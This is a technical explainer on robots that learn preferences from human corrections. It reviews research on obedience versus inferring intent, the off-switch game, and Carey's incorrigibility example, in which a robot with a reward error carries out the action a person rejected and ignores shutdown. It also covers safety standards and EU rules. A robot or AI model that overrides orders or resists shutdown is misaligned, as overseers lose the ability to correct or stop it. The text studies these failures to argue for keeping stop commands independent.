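A robot can refuse an order such as "take route C", so the question of whether to yield is sharper than it is with a push. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's preferences from the orders and then does what it estimates is best. The paper calls the second robot's average gain in reward over the first its autonomy advantage.

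Suppose the technician orders routes A, B and C in the usual proportions of 10, 60 and 30 per cent, and the fitted weights are right. Route B has the highest reward, so a robot that always takes it ignores the 40 per cent of orders that are for A or C. It also earns 0.39 points more per carry than an obedient robot, because under these assumptions those orders are all slips.

Milli and colleagues prove that, with a correct model, the best robot that infers a person's preferences never does worse on average than one that simply obeys. It does better whenever the person sometimes gives a wrong order, and it always obeys a person who never does. When people are less reliable, the robot can gain more in the long run by inferring their preferences, but it learns those preferences more slowly.

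A missing feature can reverse this result. Suppose the technician orders route C only when the floor on route B is wet. A wet floor makes B worse by 3 points, but no feature measures it. The robot that always takes B now scores 0.51 points less per carry than the obedient one, because it treats orders given for good reasons as slips.

The same thing happened in simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features. Robots that lacked some of the features disobeyed too often and could do worse than obedient ones. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still gained from inferring preferences. This is another reason to keep a feature that might be relevant.

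Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. In their setting, if the robot uses MaxEnt IRL to fit its weights to a single order, with a limit on the weights' size, it will choose the ordered action whenever some weights make that action best. A different choice therefore suggests that the feature list is incomplete. For example, if speed is the only feature, a positive weight favours the fastest motion and a negative weight the slowest. No weight makes a medium speed best, so a technician who asks for one must care about something else.

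In the test, the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks each one in this way. If too many fail the check, it keeps obeying; otherwise it starts to act on its own estimate. In simulation, this improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them when no features were missing. The simulations involved no people, so they don't show how many of a real technician's orders would fail the check. The researchers' advice to err on the side of obedience is sensible for a robot whose feature list is new.

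### The off-switch game

The most important order is the order to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot whose goal is to maximise a person's reward would let that person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose the action is worth +2 or −3 to the person, with equal chance, and only the person knows which. Acting at once has an expected value of −0.5, and switching off has a value of 0. A person who never errs allows the action only when it is worth +2, so deferring is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability ε, deferring is worth

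0.5 × 2(1 − ε) + 0.5 × (−3)ε = 1 − 2.5ε

This is 0.75 if the person errs one time in ten. Deferring is better than switching off as long as ε is below 0.4. It helps because the person's decision gives the robot information it lacks, which a switch operated at random would not.

A robot that is certain the action is worth +2 expects 2 from acting and 2(1 − ε) from deferring. Even if its certainty is mistaken, it expects to gain nothing by deferring to a perfect person and to lose by deferring to anyone else. A less certain robot can also prefer to act at once. If the person errs one time in ten, it does so when it is more than about 93 per cent sure that the action is good.

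A robot is sometimes right to override a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool, and which should not give the toddler an off switch. They also show that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies makes it less useful, especially when it has many possible actions.

The warning about a robot that is certain of its objective applies to MaxEnt IRL, because a planner treats the fitted weights as exact. If an engineer keeps several sets of weights that fit about equally well, the robot can ask a person for guidance when those sets lead to different actions. This doesn't help if the same relevant feature is missing from every set. Neth (2025) similarly argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that even a robot that values learning may not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

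Deferring can also lead to worse results when the robot and the person have different information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files. The code suits either an old or a new operating system. Only the assistant knows which system the code suits, and only the person knows which system is running. The table gives the value of running the code in each of the four equally likely cases. Not running it is worth 0.

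| Person's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without revealing the type of code, the person's best policy is to agree only on the new system. The average value is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even a perfectly rational person is better off if the assistant sometimes doesn't ask. If the assistant could tell the person everything it knew, always deferring would be among the best policies. For the same reason, a robot arm that asks permission should report what its sensors show, such as a slipping grip.

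### Carey's objection and the replies

In the off-switch game, the robot is uncertain about the right possibilities. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when a programming error removes the right answer from the list. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the game between person and robot described earlier.)

In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 point. A risky one is worth 2 points to half of the people and −50 to the other half. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and calculates the risky action's value as 2 or 54. This robot is still uncertain about what the person wants, but both values are higher than 1, so an instruction to shut down cannot change its choice of the risky action.

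In 5 per cent of cases, the robot has the error and the person loses 50 points, which reduces the average by 2.5 points. No one can gain more than 2 points in the other cases, so the average is negative whatever instructions people give. If the program instead forces the robot to obey a shutdown command, people can order the safe action and shut down any robot that tries the risky one. The average is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

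The forced shutdown works only if the robot cannot avoid situations where someone can trigger it. Carey therefore proposes a small shutdown module with code that engineers can verify separately, and a robot with no incentive to disable it. This second requirement is much easier to meet for a workshop arm that can only choose between carrying routes than for a very capable general system, because the arm has few ways to interfere with its stop button.

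Carey also found a weakness in the ten-order test. Suppose a program records "stop" and "slow down" as the same command and always responds by slowing down. Its predictions of the technician's orders look perfect, so it passes the test even though it never obeys an order to stop.

Freedman and Gleave (2022) partly defend the original approach in their reply, *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*. ("Corrigibility" is a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.) Gleave accepts that wrong models are a real problem but points out that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. A robot that asked permission before touching every plate would be useless, so Freedman and Gleave prefer one that asks when it is uncertain.

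They also found that in a game of 100 rounds, a robot that hears "shut down" after its first proposal may stay on, because a later proposal could be better. Adding "wait" as a third answer solves this, since the person can then reject a proposal without ending the game. The robot also defers less when the person makes mistakes or when answering its questions is a burden. However, most of the failures they studied were cautious ones, in which the robot paused instead of carrying out the rejected action.

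This is reassuring for a robot whose reward function is roughly right, but it doesn't answer Carey's example, where the robot carries out exactly the action that the person rejected. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes separate reward functions for deference and for access to the off switch, both of which always outrank the task reward. This prevents a mistaken task reward from outweighing a stop command, but the guarantee is mathematical and depends on a correct implementation. For a workshop robot, Carey seems right to conclude that learned preferences can guide ordinary requests but that the stop command should not depend on them.

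### Accepting, limiting and reversing updates

The evidence for the practical options is uneven.

| Option | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Learn little from a push that the features explain poorly | User study with a real arm, 12 people |
| Change only one weight per push | User study with a real arm, 12 people |
| Ask the person to teach a missing feature | Experiments on a real arm; novices in simulation only |
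| Obey at first and check for missing features | Simulation only |
| Stop and ask for clarification when confidence is low | Proposal by Bobu and colleagues |
| Limit the size of each change, restrict who may teach, log updates, keep earlier versions | Ordinary engineering precautions that none of these studies tested |

It is easy to limit how much one push can change each weight. With a limit of 10 per cent, the push from route A to route C raises the share of C to 54 per cent instead of 96. An accidental push then does less harm, but the technician may have to repeat a deliberate correction.

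The arm can yield to someone without learning from them, so the robot can restrict who teaches it. The arm should give way to a visitor as readily as to the technician, but only people who have signed in and know how the robot learns need to be able to change its weights. This restriction doesn't prevent mistakes by authorised people, and it could exclude someone with a legitimate preference, such as a new colleague who wants more space.

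A useful log would record each push, the planned and corrected paths, the estimated confidence, and the weights before and after. Accidental bumps will probably be scattered around the workspace, so if the robot records several unexplained pushes at the same point in the aisle, an engineer should look for a missing feature, such as the cable.

With the simple push rule, an engineer can subtract the effect of one push exactly, but this can cause problems if a later push has already corrected for it. Suppose an accidental push moved the arm from A to C, and the technician later pushed it back. The two updates cancel out, returning the weights to their starting values. Deleting only the accidental update would leave the technician's correction in place, with weights of −3.98 for length and −3.28 for closeness. The robot would then penalize a close step less than an extra time step, and would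 prefer the route that passes closest to the person. It is safer to restore the version saved before the accident and review every later push before applying it again.

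## Keeping physical safety independent of what is learned

Size limits, logs and saved versions make a robot less likely to learn a bad reward, but they can't stop an arm that is about to hit someone. That protection must come from equipment and software that behave the same way whatever the reward weights are.

### Why a penalty is not a limit

With the weights fitted to the three carrying routes, one step near the technician lowers a route's score as much as 1.72 extra steps of length. A shortcut that saves two steps but takes one step near the technician therefore scores higher than the wide route, since it gains 4.96 points for length and loses only 4.28 for closeness. A penalty ten times as large would only raise that figure to 17.2 steps, and a blocked aisle in a large workshop could easily make the wide route that much longer.

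The weights are also learned from how people behave around each other. A technician who squeezes past a colleague relies on both of them to lean away. A robot that copies this trade-off may leave the same small gap without being able to lean away itself.

A safety constraint restricts the choice of paths instead. The planner maximises

θ·f(τ) over paths with d(t) ≥ d_min at every moment *t*

where d(t) is the distance between the arm and the nearest person. No saving in time can make up for breaking the limit. The doctoral thesis *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* likewise warns that optimising a reward alone can fail to capture hard requirements such as safety. The hanger robot's rule against actions worth much less than the best one is not a safety limit either, because its estimates of worth depend on the learned reward.

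*ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a task in which the robot cannot avoid contact. A simulated arm takes a small object from a person's open palm and should press with no more than 50 newtons. When the reward covered only reaching the object, the arm exceeded this limit in 52 per cent of runs. Adding a term that rewarded gentle contact and penalised excessive force reduced the rate to 13 per cent. Further tuning, with extra terms for smooth motion and for slowing down near the hand, reduced it to 0.2 per cent. At that rate, a robot that made a thousand handovers a day would still press too hard about twice a day.

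Two other algorithms, which treat the force limit as a constraint during training, exceeded it in 2.4 and 0.2 per cent of cases. Policies trained this way usually stay within the limit, but not always, so a separate mechanism still has to enforce it while the robot is running.

### Stopping, keeping apart and limiting force

ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of the international standard ISO 10218, has separate clauses for three protections that don't depend on a learned reward, including the protective stop and the emergency stop. The simplest is the protective stop, in which a safety device halts the arm without input from the planner, for example when a laser scanner detects someone in a forbidden zone. A person triggers the emergency stop by pressing a button.

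Speed and separation monitoring keeps the arm far enough away that it can stop before a person reaches it. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots, defines the minimum distance as a sum, which in slightly simplified form is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the arm takes to stop, and B is the distance it covers while braking. C allows for how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions.

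Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the speed assumed in the specification when the system doesn't measure it. The arm moves at 0.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3, and the margins C and Z add up to 0.1 metres.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the arm reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Arm moves before braking | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.05 |
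| Arm moves while braking | ½ × 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.075 |
| Margins | | 0.10 |
| Total | | 0.865 |

The arm therefore has to start braking when the person is about 0.87 metres away. The braking line assumes that the arm slows down steadily. If it kept nearly all its speed until the last moment, the total would be 0.94 metres, so an engineer should use measured stopping distances where possible.

The person's walking accounts for most of the required distance. A slower arm helps mainly because it stops sooner, which gives the person less time to approach. With the same deceleration, the required distance is 0.54 metres for an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second and 1.62 metres for one moving at 1 metre per second.

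In the tray example, a step counts as close if the gripper is within 30 centimetres of the technician, but separation monitoring would stop the arm long before it got that near. To keep moving at 30 centimetres, the arm would have to slow to less than 4 centimetres per second. A planner that doesn't account for the separation distance will keep choosing routes that end in a stop, so the engineer should give the planner the same limit, even though a separate safety controller enforces it.

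Closer work requires power and force limiting, which allows contact but keeps it gentle enough not to injure. A simple model treats the contact as a spring. If all the energy of the collision goes into compressing the spring, the peak force is

F = v√(μk)

where *v* is the relative speed and *k* is the stiffness of the contact. The effective mass μ is m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H), for a robot of moving mass m_R and a body part of mass m_H.

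If an arm with a moving mass of 5 kilograms hits a free hand of 0.6 kilograms at 0.5 metres per second, and the stiffness is 75,000 newtons per metre, the peak force is about 100 newtons. If the hand is resting against the bench and cannot move away, the reduced mass μ rises to the full 5 kilograms and the peak force to about 306 newtons. ISO/TS 15066 sets different limits for different parts of the body, with stricter limits for clamping than for brief contact. It also limits pressure, because a screwdriver does far more damage than a padded gripper at the same force.

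### The 2025 standard and the older specification

According to The Robot Report, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 took over the requirements for collaborative work that were previously in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. The specification is still in use, however. ISO (2025) presents the revised standard as complementing it, and the American standards body ANSI sells the specification and both parts of the standard as a package for collaborative robots. *Warning! Explicit Content*, an article in the trade magazine Machine Design, predicts that the specification will eventually become its own standard. For a new installation, the 2025 standard is the sensible starting point, with the specification as a supplement.

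According to the equipment maker IDEC, the revision also replaced the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". The change is useful because a light arm that is harmless with an empty gripper may be dangerous with a knife. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* explains that Part 1 is for robot manufacturers and Part 2 is for companies that combine a robot with tools, parts and a workspace. An arm that meets Part 1 may therefore still not be safe for carrying bolts past a technician.

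### Filters that override learned actions

A protective stop is reliable but interrupts the work. A filter between the planner and the motors can be less disruptive, because it changes only the commands that would break a limit. The most common kind uses a control barrier function *h*, which is positive in safe states and negative in dangerous ones. In its simplest form, the filter allows an action only if

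(h(s′) − h(s))/Δt + c·h(s) ≥ 0

where Δt is the time between commands, s′ is the next state and *c* is a positive constant. The safety margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero.

Suppose *h* is the distance to the technician minus 0.3 metres, and *c* is 1 per second. At 0.8 metres, *h* is 0.5 metres, so the arm may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second. At 0.4 metres, it may approach at up to 0.1 metres per second. If the planner commands 0.5 metres per second towards the technician and 0.2 sideways at this distance, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.1 and leaves the sideways motion unchanged. Checking only whether the next position is safe would not be enough, because a fast arm can be in a safe position but unable to stop in time.

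The example assumes that the technician stands still. If the technician walks towards the arm at 0.3 metres per second, the arm has to retreat at 0.2 metres per second to satisfy the condition, which it cannot do if there is a wall behind it. The filter also needs the technician's position and a model of how the arm will respond to a command. Separation monitoring, which makes a pessimistic assumption about walking speed, is therefore worth keeping as well.

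A barrier can also serve as a penalty during training, but it then gives much weaker protection. *Safe Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Control Barrier Function* (Yang, Chen and Gombolay, 2022) added a penalty for violating the barrier condition to the training objective of AIRL, the adversarial method described earlier. The collision rate fell from 58 to 49 per cent for a simulated racing car among eight obstacles, and from 61 to 31 per cent for a simulated drone. The paper attributes the remaining collisions to the balance between safety and reaching the goal, and suggests a filter as a next step.

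### Personal limits in the SECURE study

Yang, Chen and colleagues built that filter in a system called SECURE, described in *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (2024). SECURE learns the barrier from the person who will work beside the robot. To avoid anyone having to demonstrate an injury, the robot stands still while the person moves their arm around it and marks which positions feel too close. A neural network then learns to give positive values to the safe states and negative values to the near-dangerous ones.

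While the robot is running, SECURE draws a batch of possible actions from the learned policy and discards those that fail the barrier condition. If enough remain, it averages them, because the average tends to reflect the learned behavior. But the average can be unsafe, as when the robot could safely pass a person on the left or the right and the average of those actions points straight at the person. SECURE therefore checks the average and, if it is unsafe, uses the safe action closest to it. If too few actions are safe, SECURE searches more widely.

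The table compares SECURE with plain AIRL. The simulated results are averages over ten training runs, and the results on the real arm come from ten trials per method.

| Task | AIRL, success | AIRL, dangerous | SECURE, success | SECURE, dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car among 16 moving cars | 46.8% | 75.4% | 49.2% | 4.2% |
| Simulated arm pushing a top-heavy block | 52.9% | 31.3% | 96.6% | 0% |
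| Real arm cutting food beside a person | 80% | 100% | 90% | 0% |

Overriding actions clearly worked better than penalising them, and it did not make the robot worse at its tasks. The real arm made no contact in ten trials, but that result is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true contact rate of up to 26 per cent.

The learned barrier also makes mistakes. In a simple simulation where the correct barrier was known, a network trained on 1,600 labelled states classified 4.1 per cent of the unsafe states as safe. SECURE reportedly still performed well with up to half of its labels wrong. But safe and unsafe labels contain no information if half of them are flipped at random, so the tests may not be very sensitive to a bad barrier.

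Twelve people then taught a real arm to place a cup of coffee while they reached for books nearby. Each person's session took less than an hour. Participants gave the highest safety ratings, 35.4 out of 42, to a robot that had learned the task from everyone and the limits from the individual. One participant described their own barrier as "exactly how I defined my comfort zone". Another felt that the robot was aiming the cup at their face when it used the pooled barrier. The differences in ratings were not statistically significant, and the ratings, like those from the letter-assembly study, measure how safe people felt.

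The paper accurately describes its results as empirical assurances, not absolute guarantees. A barrier of this kind is a good way to keep the robot at a distance each worker finds comfortable, as long as a fixed limit lies inside it.

### A filter with a fixed limit

Mulkana and colleagues used a filter that doesn't learn. It caps the kinetic energy of the gripper at 0.3 joules, which limits its speed to 0.8 metres per second for their assumed mass of 0.93 kilograms. If the learned policy commands a higher speed, the filter reduces the speed and keeps the direction. On a real arm, the filtered policy took objects from the palms of 12 people in 360 trials, and the contact force always stayed below 10 newtons.

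The paper argues that the energy cap guarantees a force below 50 newtons, but the force also depends on the stiffness of the contact. With the stiffness in the earlier example, 0.3 joules could produce a peak of about 210 newtons against a hand that cannot move. The calculation also counts only the mass of the gripper, although the arm's moving links carry energy too. The measured forces are therefore better evidence than the proof. Even so, if the 360 trials were independent, they would rule out only failure rates above about 0.8 per cent.

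According to the paper, the filter also made the robot less accurate, as did differences between the simulator and the real arm. In 30 separate reaching tests, half of the movements ended within a centimetre of the target, and some people in the handover trials adjusted their hands to help.

### Learning where the robot may not go

Demonstrations can also reveal rules that nobody has written down, such as "never reach over the test bench". Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the maximum-entropy model to find them. They start with a known reward and remove every path that breaks a proposed set of rules C:

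P(τ|C) = exp(R(τ)) / Z(C) if τ obeys C, and 0 otherwise

Z(C) adds up the weights of the permitted paths only. Banning something that no demonstration contains makes Z(C) smaller, and so makes every recorded demonstration more probable. The best ban removes as much expected behaviour as possible without ruling out any demonstration. For example, if people would normally cross the middle of a room but nobody does in the demonstrations, something is probably in the way.

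Banning something that never happens in the demonstrations cannot make them less probable, so without further restrictions, the most likely set of rules forbids everything the demonstrators didn't do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this problem by adding one simple ban at a time and stopping when the next one improves the fit by less than a threshold.

The carrying routes show how fragile this is. The model expects the technician to take route A on 10 per cent of carries. Suppose ten new carries all follow B or C. Banning the last step of A divides the probability of each recorded carry by 0.9, which raises its logarithm by 0.105. This exceeds the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their examples, so the program would add the ban. But a technician with no such rule would avoid A for ten carries in a row about 35 per cent of the time. The threshold also doesn't take the number of demonstrations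 into account. A hundred carries without A would be very strong evidence of a rule, yet the improvement per carry would still be 0.105.

In one test, 16 volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The program learned the reward from walks without the obstacle, then looked for constraints that explained the paths people took when it was there. It found the obstacle but also marked three empty places as forbidden. The method can learn a rule only if no demonstration breaks it, so a technician who reached over the test bench once in fifty carries would keep it from learning that rule.

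Later methods relax some of the assumptions. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) uses causal entropy to handle uncertain outcomes. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, MOCI, that allows for several people who share the same rules but have different preferences. On small grids with two types of simulated walker, MOCI found 95.5 per cent of the forbidden squares, and 87 per cent of the squares it marked were forbidden. Most of the squares it wrongly marked were presumably ones that neither type of walker had a reason to visit. A version that assumed only one type of walker did almost as well, so modelling separate preferences did little to help find the rules.

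Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) address the problem of unvisited places more directly in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. Their program uses safe demonstrations to learn how the robot moves, then simulates small variations on each demonstration. It treats a variation as forbidden only if it would have earned more reward than the demonstration. An expert who never takes a more rewarding shortcut probably has a reason to avoid it, but may stay out of a distant corner simply because going there would earn no extra reward.

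In four simulated mazes, robots that planned with the learned bans spent 4 to 9 per cent of their time in forbidden areas, compared with 14 to 21 per cent for an earlier method, which also needed data from potentially unsafe behaviour. Some of these violations came from the controller, which cut corners up to 6 per cent of the time even with a perfect map. Learning bans this way also assumes that the expert is optimal and the reward is correct. If the technician avoids a shortcut out of habit, or because of a cable that no feature measures, the program will treat the shortcut as forbidden.

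Better demonstrations can help too. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a program that chooses start and goal positions so that the demonstrations cover areas where the learned rules are most uncertain. In the workshop, it might prompt the technician to carry a tray between two points when the shortest path between them crosses such an area. Prabhakar and Billard (2021), in *Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations*, learn a safety filter from failures as well as successes. Nobody has to mark when an attempt went wrong, because the program treats states that also occur in successful attempts as safe. They have tested this only in a preliminary simulation with one obstacle.

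Learning an unnecessary ban makes the arm take a detour, but missing a necessary one can send the arm into a person. Learned rules should therefore add to the fixed limits and never relax them. Even adding a ban needs some care, because the detour may take the arm past someone else.

### What to check after an update

A risk assessment covers the behaviour the assessors considered, and a learned reward can change that behaviour without changing any safety setting. In the previous sections, a single push from route A to route C raised C's share from 30 to 96 per cent. If route C passes a rack where the arm could trap someone's elbow, the push more than triples how often that danger arises. BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British edition of Part 2, has a clause on assessing the risk of contact between moving parts and operators.

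The table applies this principle to the workshop. The list is a practical suggestion and does not come from the standard.

| What changed | What to check again |
|---|---|
| Reward weights | Whether the new routes stay inside the assessed space, where they could trap a hand, and how often they pass each person |
| Features or learned bans | The same points, plus places where a ban causes a detour or a sudden stop |
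| Speed or load | Stopping time, separation distance and contact force |
| Tool, gripper or part | Contact force and pressure, sharp edges, and the effect of dropping the part |
| Layout of the workspace or the people who use it | The whole assessment |
| Safety sensors, controller or limits | The whole assessment, with new tests of every safety function |

It is better to assess the worst behaviour that the fixed limits permit than the routes the robot currently takes. Those routes can change with every push, and repeating a full assessment each time would make learning on the job pointless. The engineer measures contact forces at the highest permitted speed and load, in every place where the arm could trap someone. Updates that stay within the limits need only a short automatic check, and if an update fails, the robot restores the previous weights.

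This works only if the learning program cannot alter the limits, so they should be in a separate safety controller that the program has no permission to write to. The 2025 standard has clauses on setting the parameters of safety functions and on cybersecurity, both of which matter more when a robot accepts updates over a network.

### European law on machines that keep learning

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It adds requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", which could include a robot that updates its reward from corrections. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that can be foreseen from how the behaviour is meant to evolve. The control system must not let the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any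 time to keep it safe. A risk assessment that covers everything the fixed limits permit fits these requirements well.

Under the Regulation, the manufacturer needs an outside body to assess any self-evolving machine-learning system that ensures a safety function. A learned preference for wide routes doesn't perform a safety function if a separate controller keeps the arm away from people, but a learned barrier like SECURE's could well perform one if it were the only thing preventing a collision. Keeping the safety functions fixed therefore makes approval simpler as well as the robot safer.

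Someone who changes a machine after its sale can also take on the manufacturer's duties. This happens if the manufacturer did not plan the change, the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs significant new protection. A manufacturer that intends its robots to learn on the job should therefore define the planned changes in advance.

Following ISO 10218 does not automatically show that a robot meets the new rules. The European annex to Part 2 links that part's clauses to the 2006 Directive. According to BSI's edition, a robot that complies with the standard is presumed to conform to that Directive only while the EU's Official Journal lists the standard. The requirements on self-evolving behaviour need separate attention.

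The EU's AI Act may add duties if a learned component counts as high-risk. The original Act classed AI safety components of machinery as high-risk when the law required an outside assessment. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). A manufacturer should check how the amended Act treats machinery before relying on either date. The Machinery Regulation's requirements apply well before both dates.
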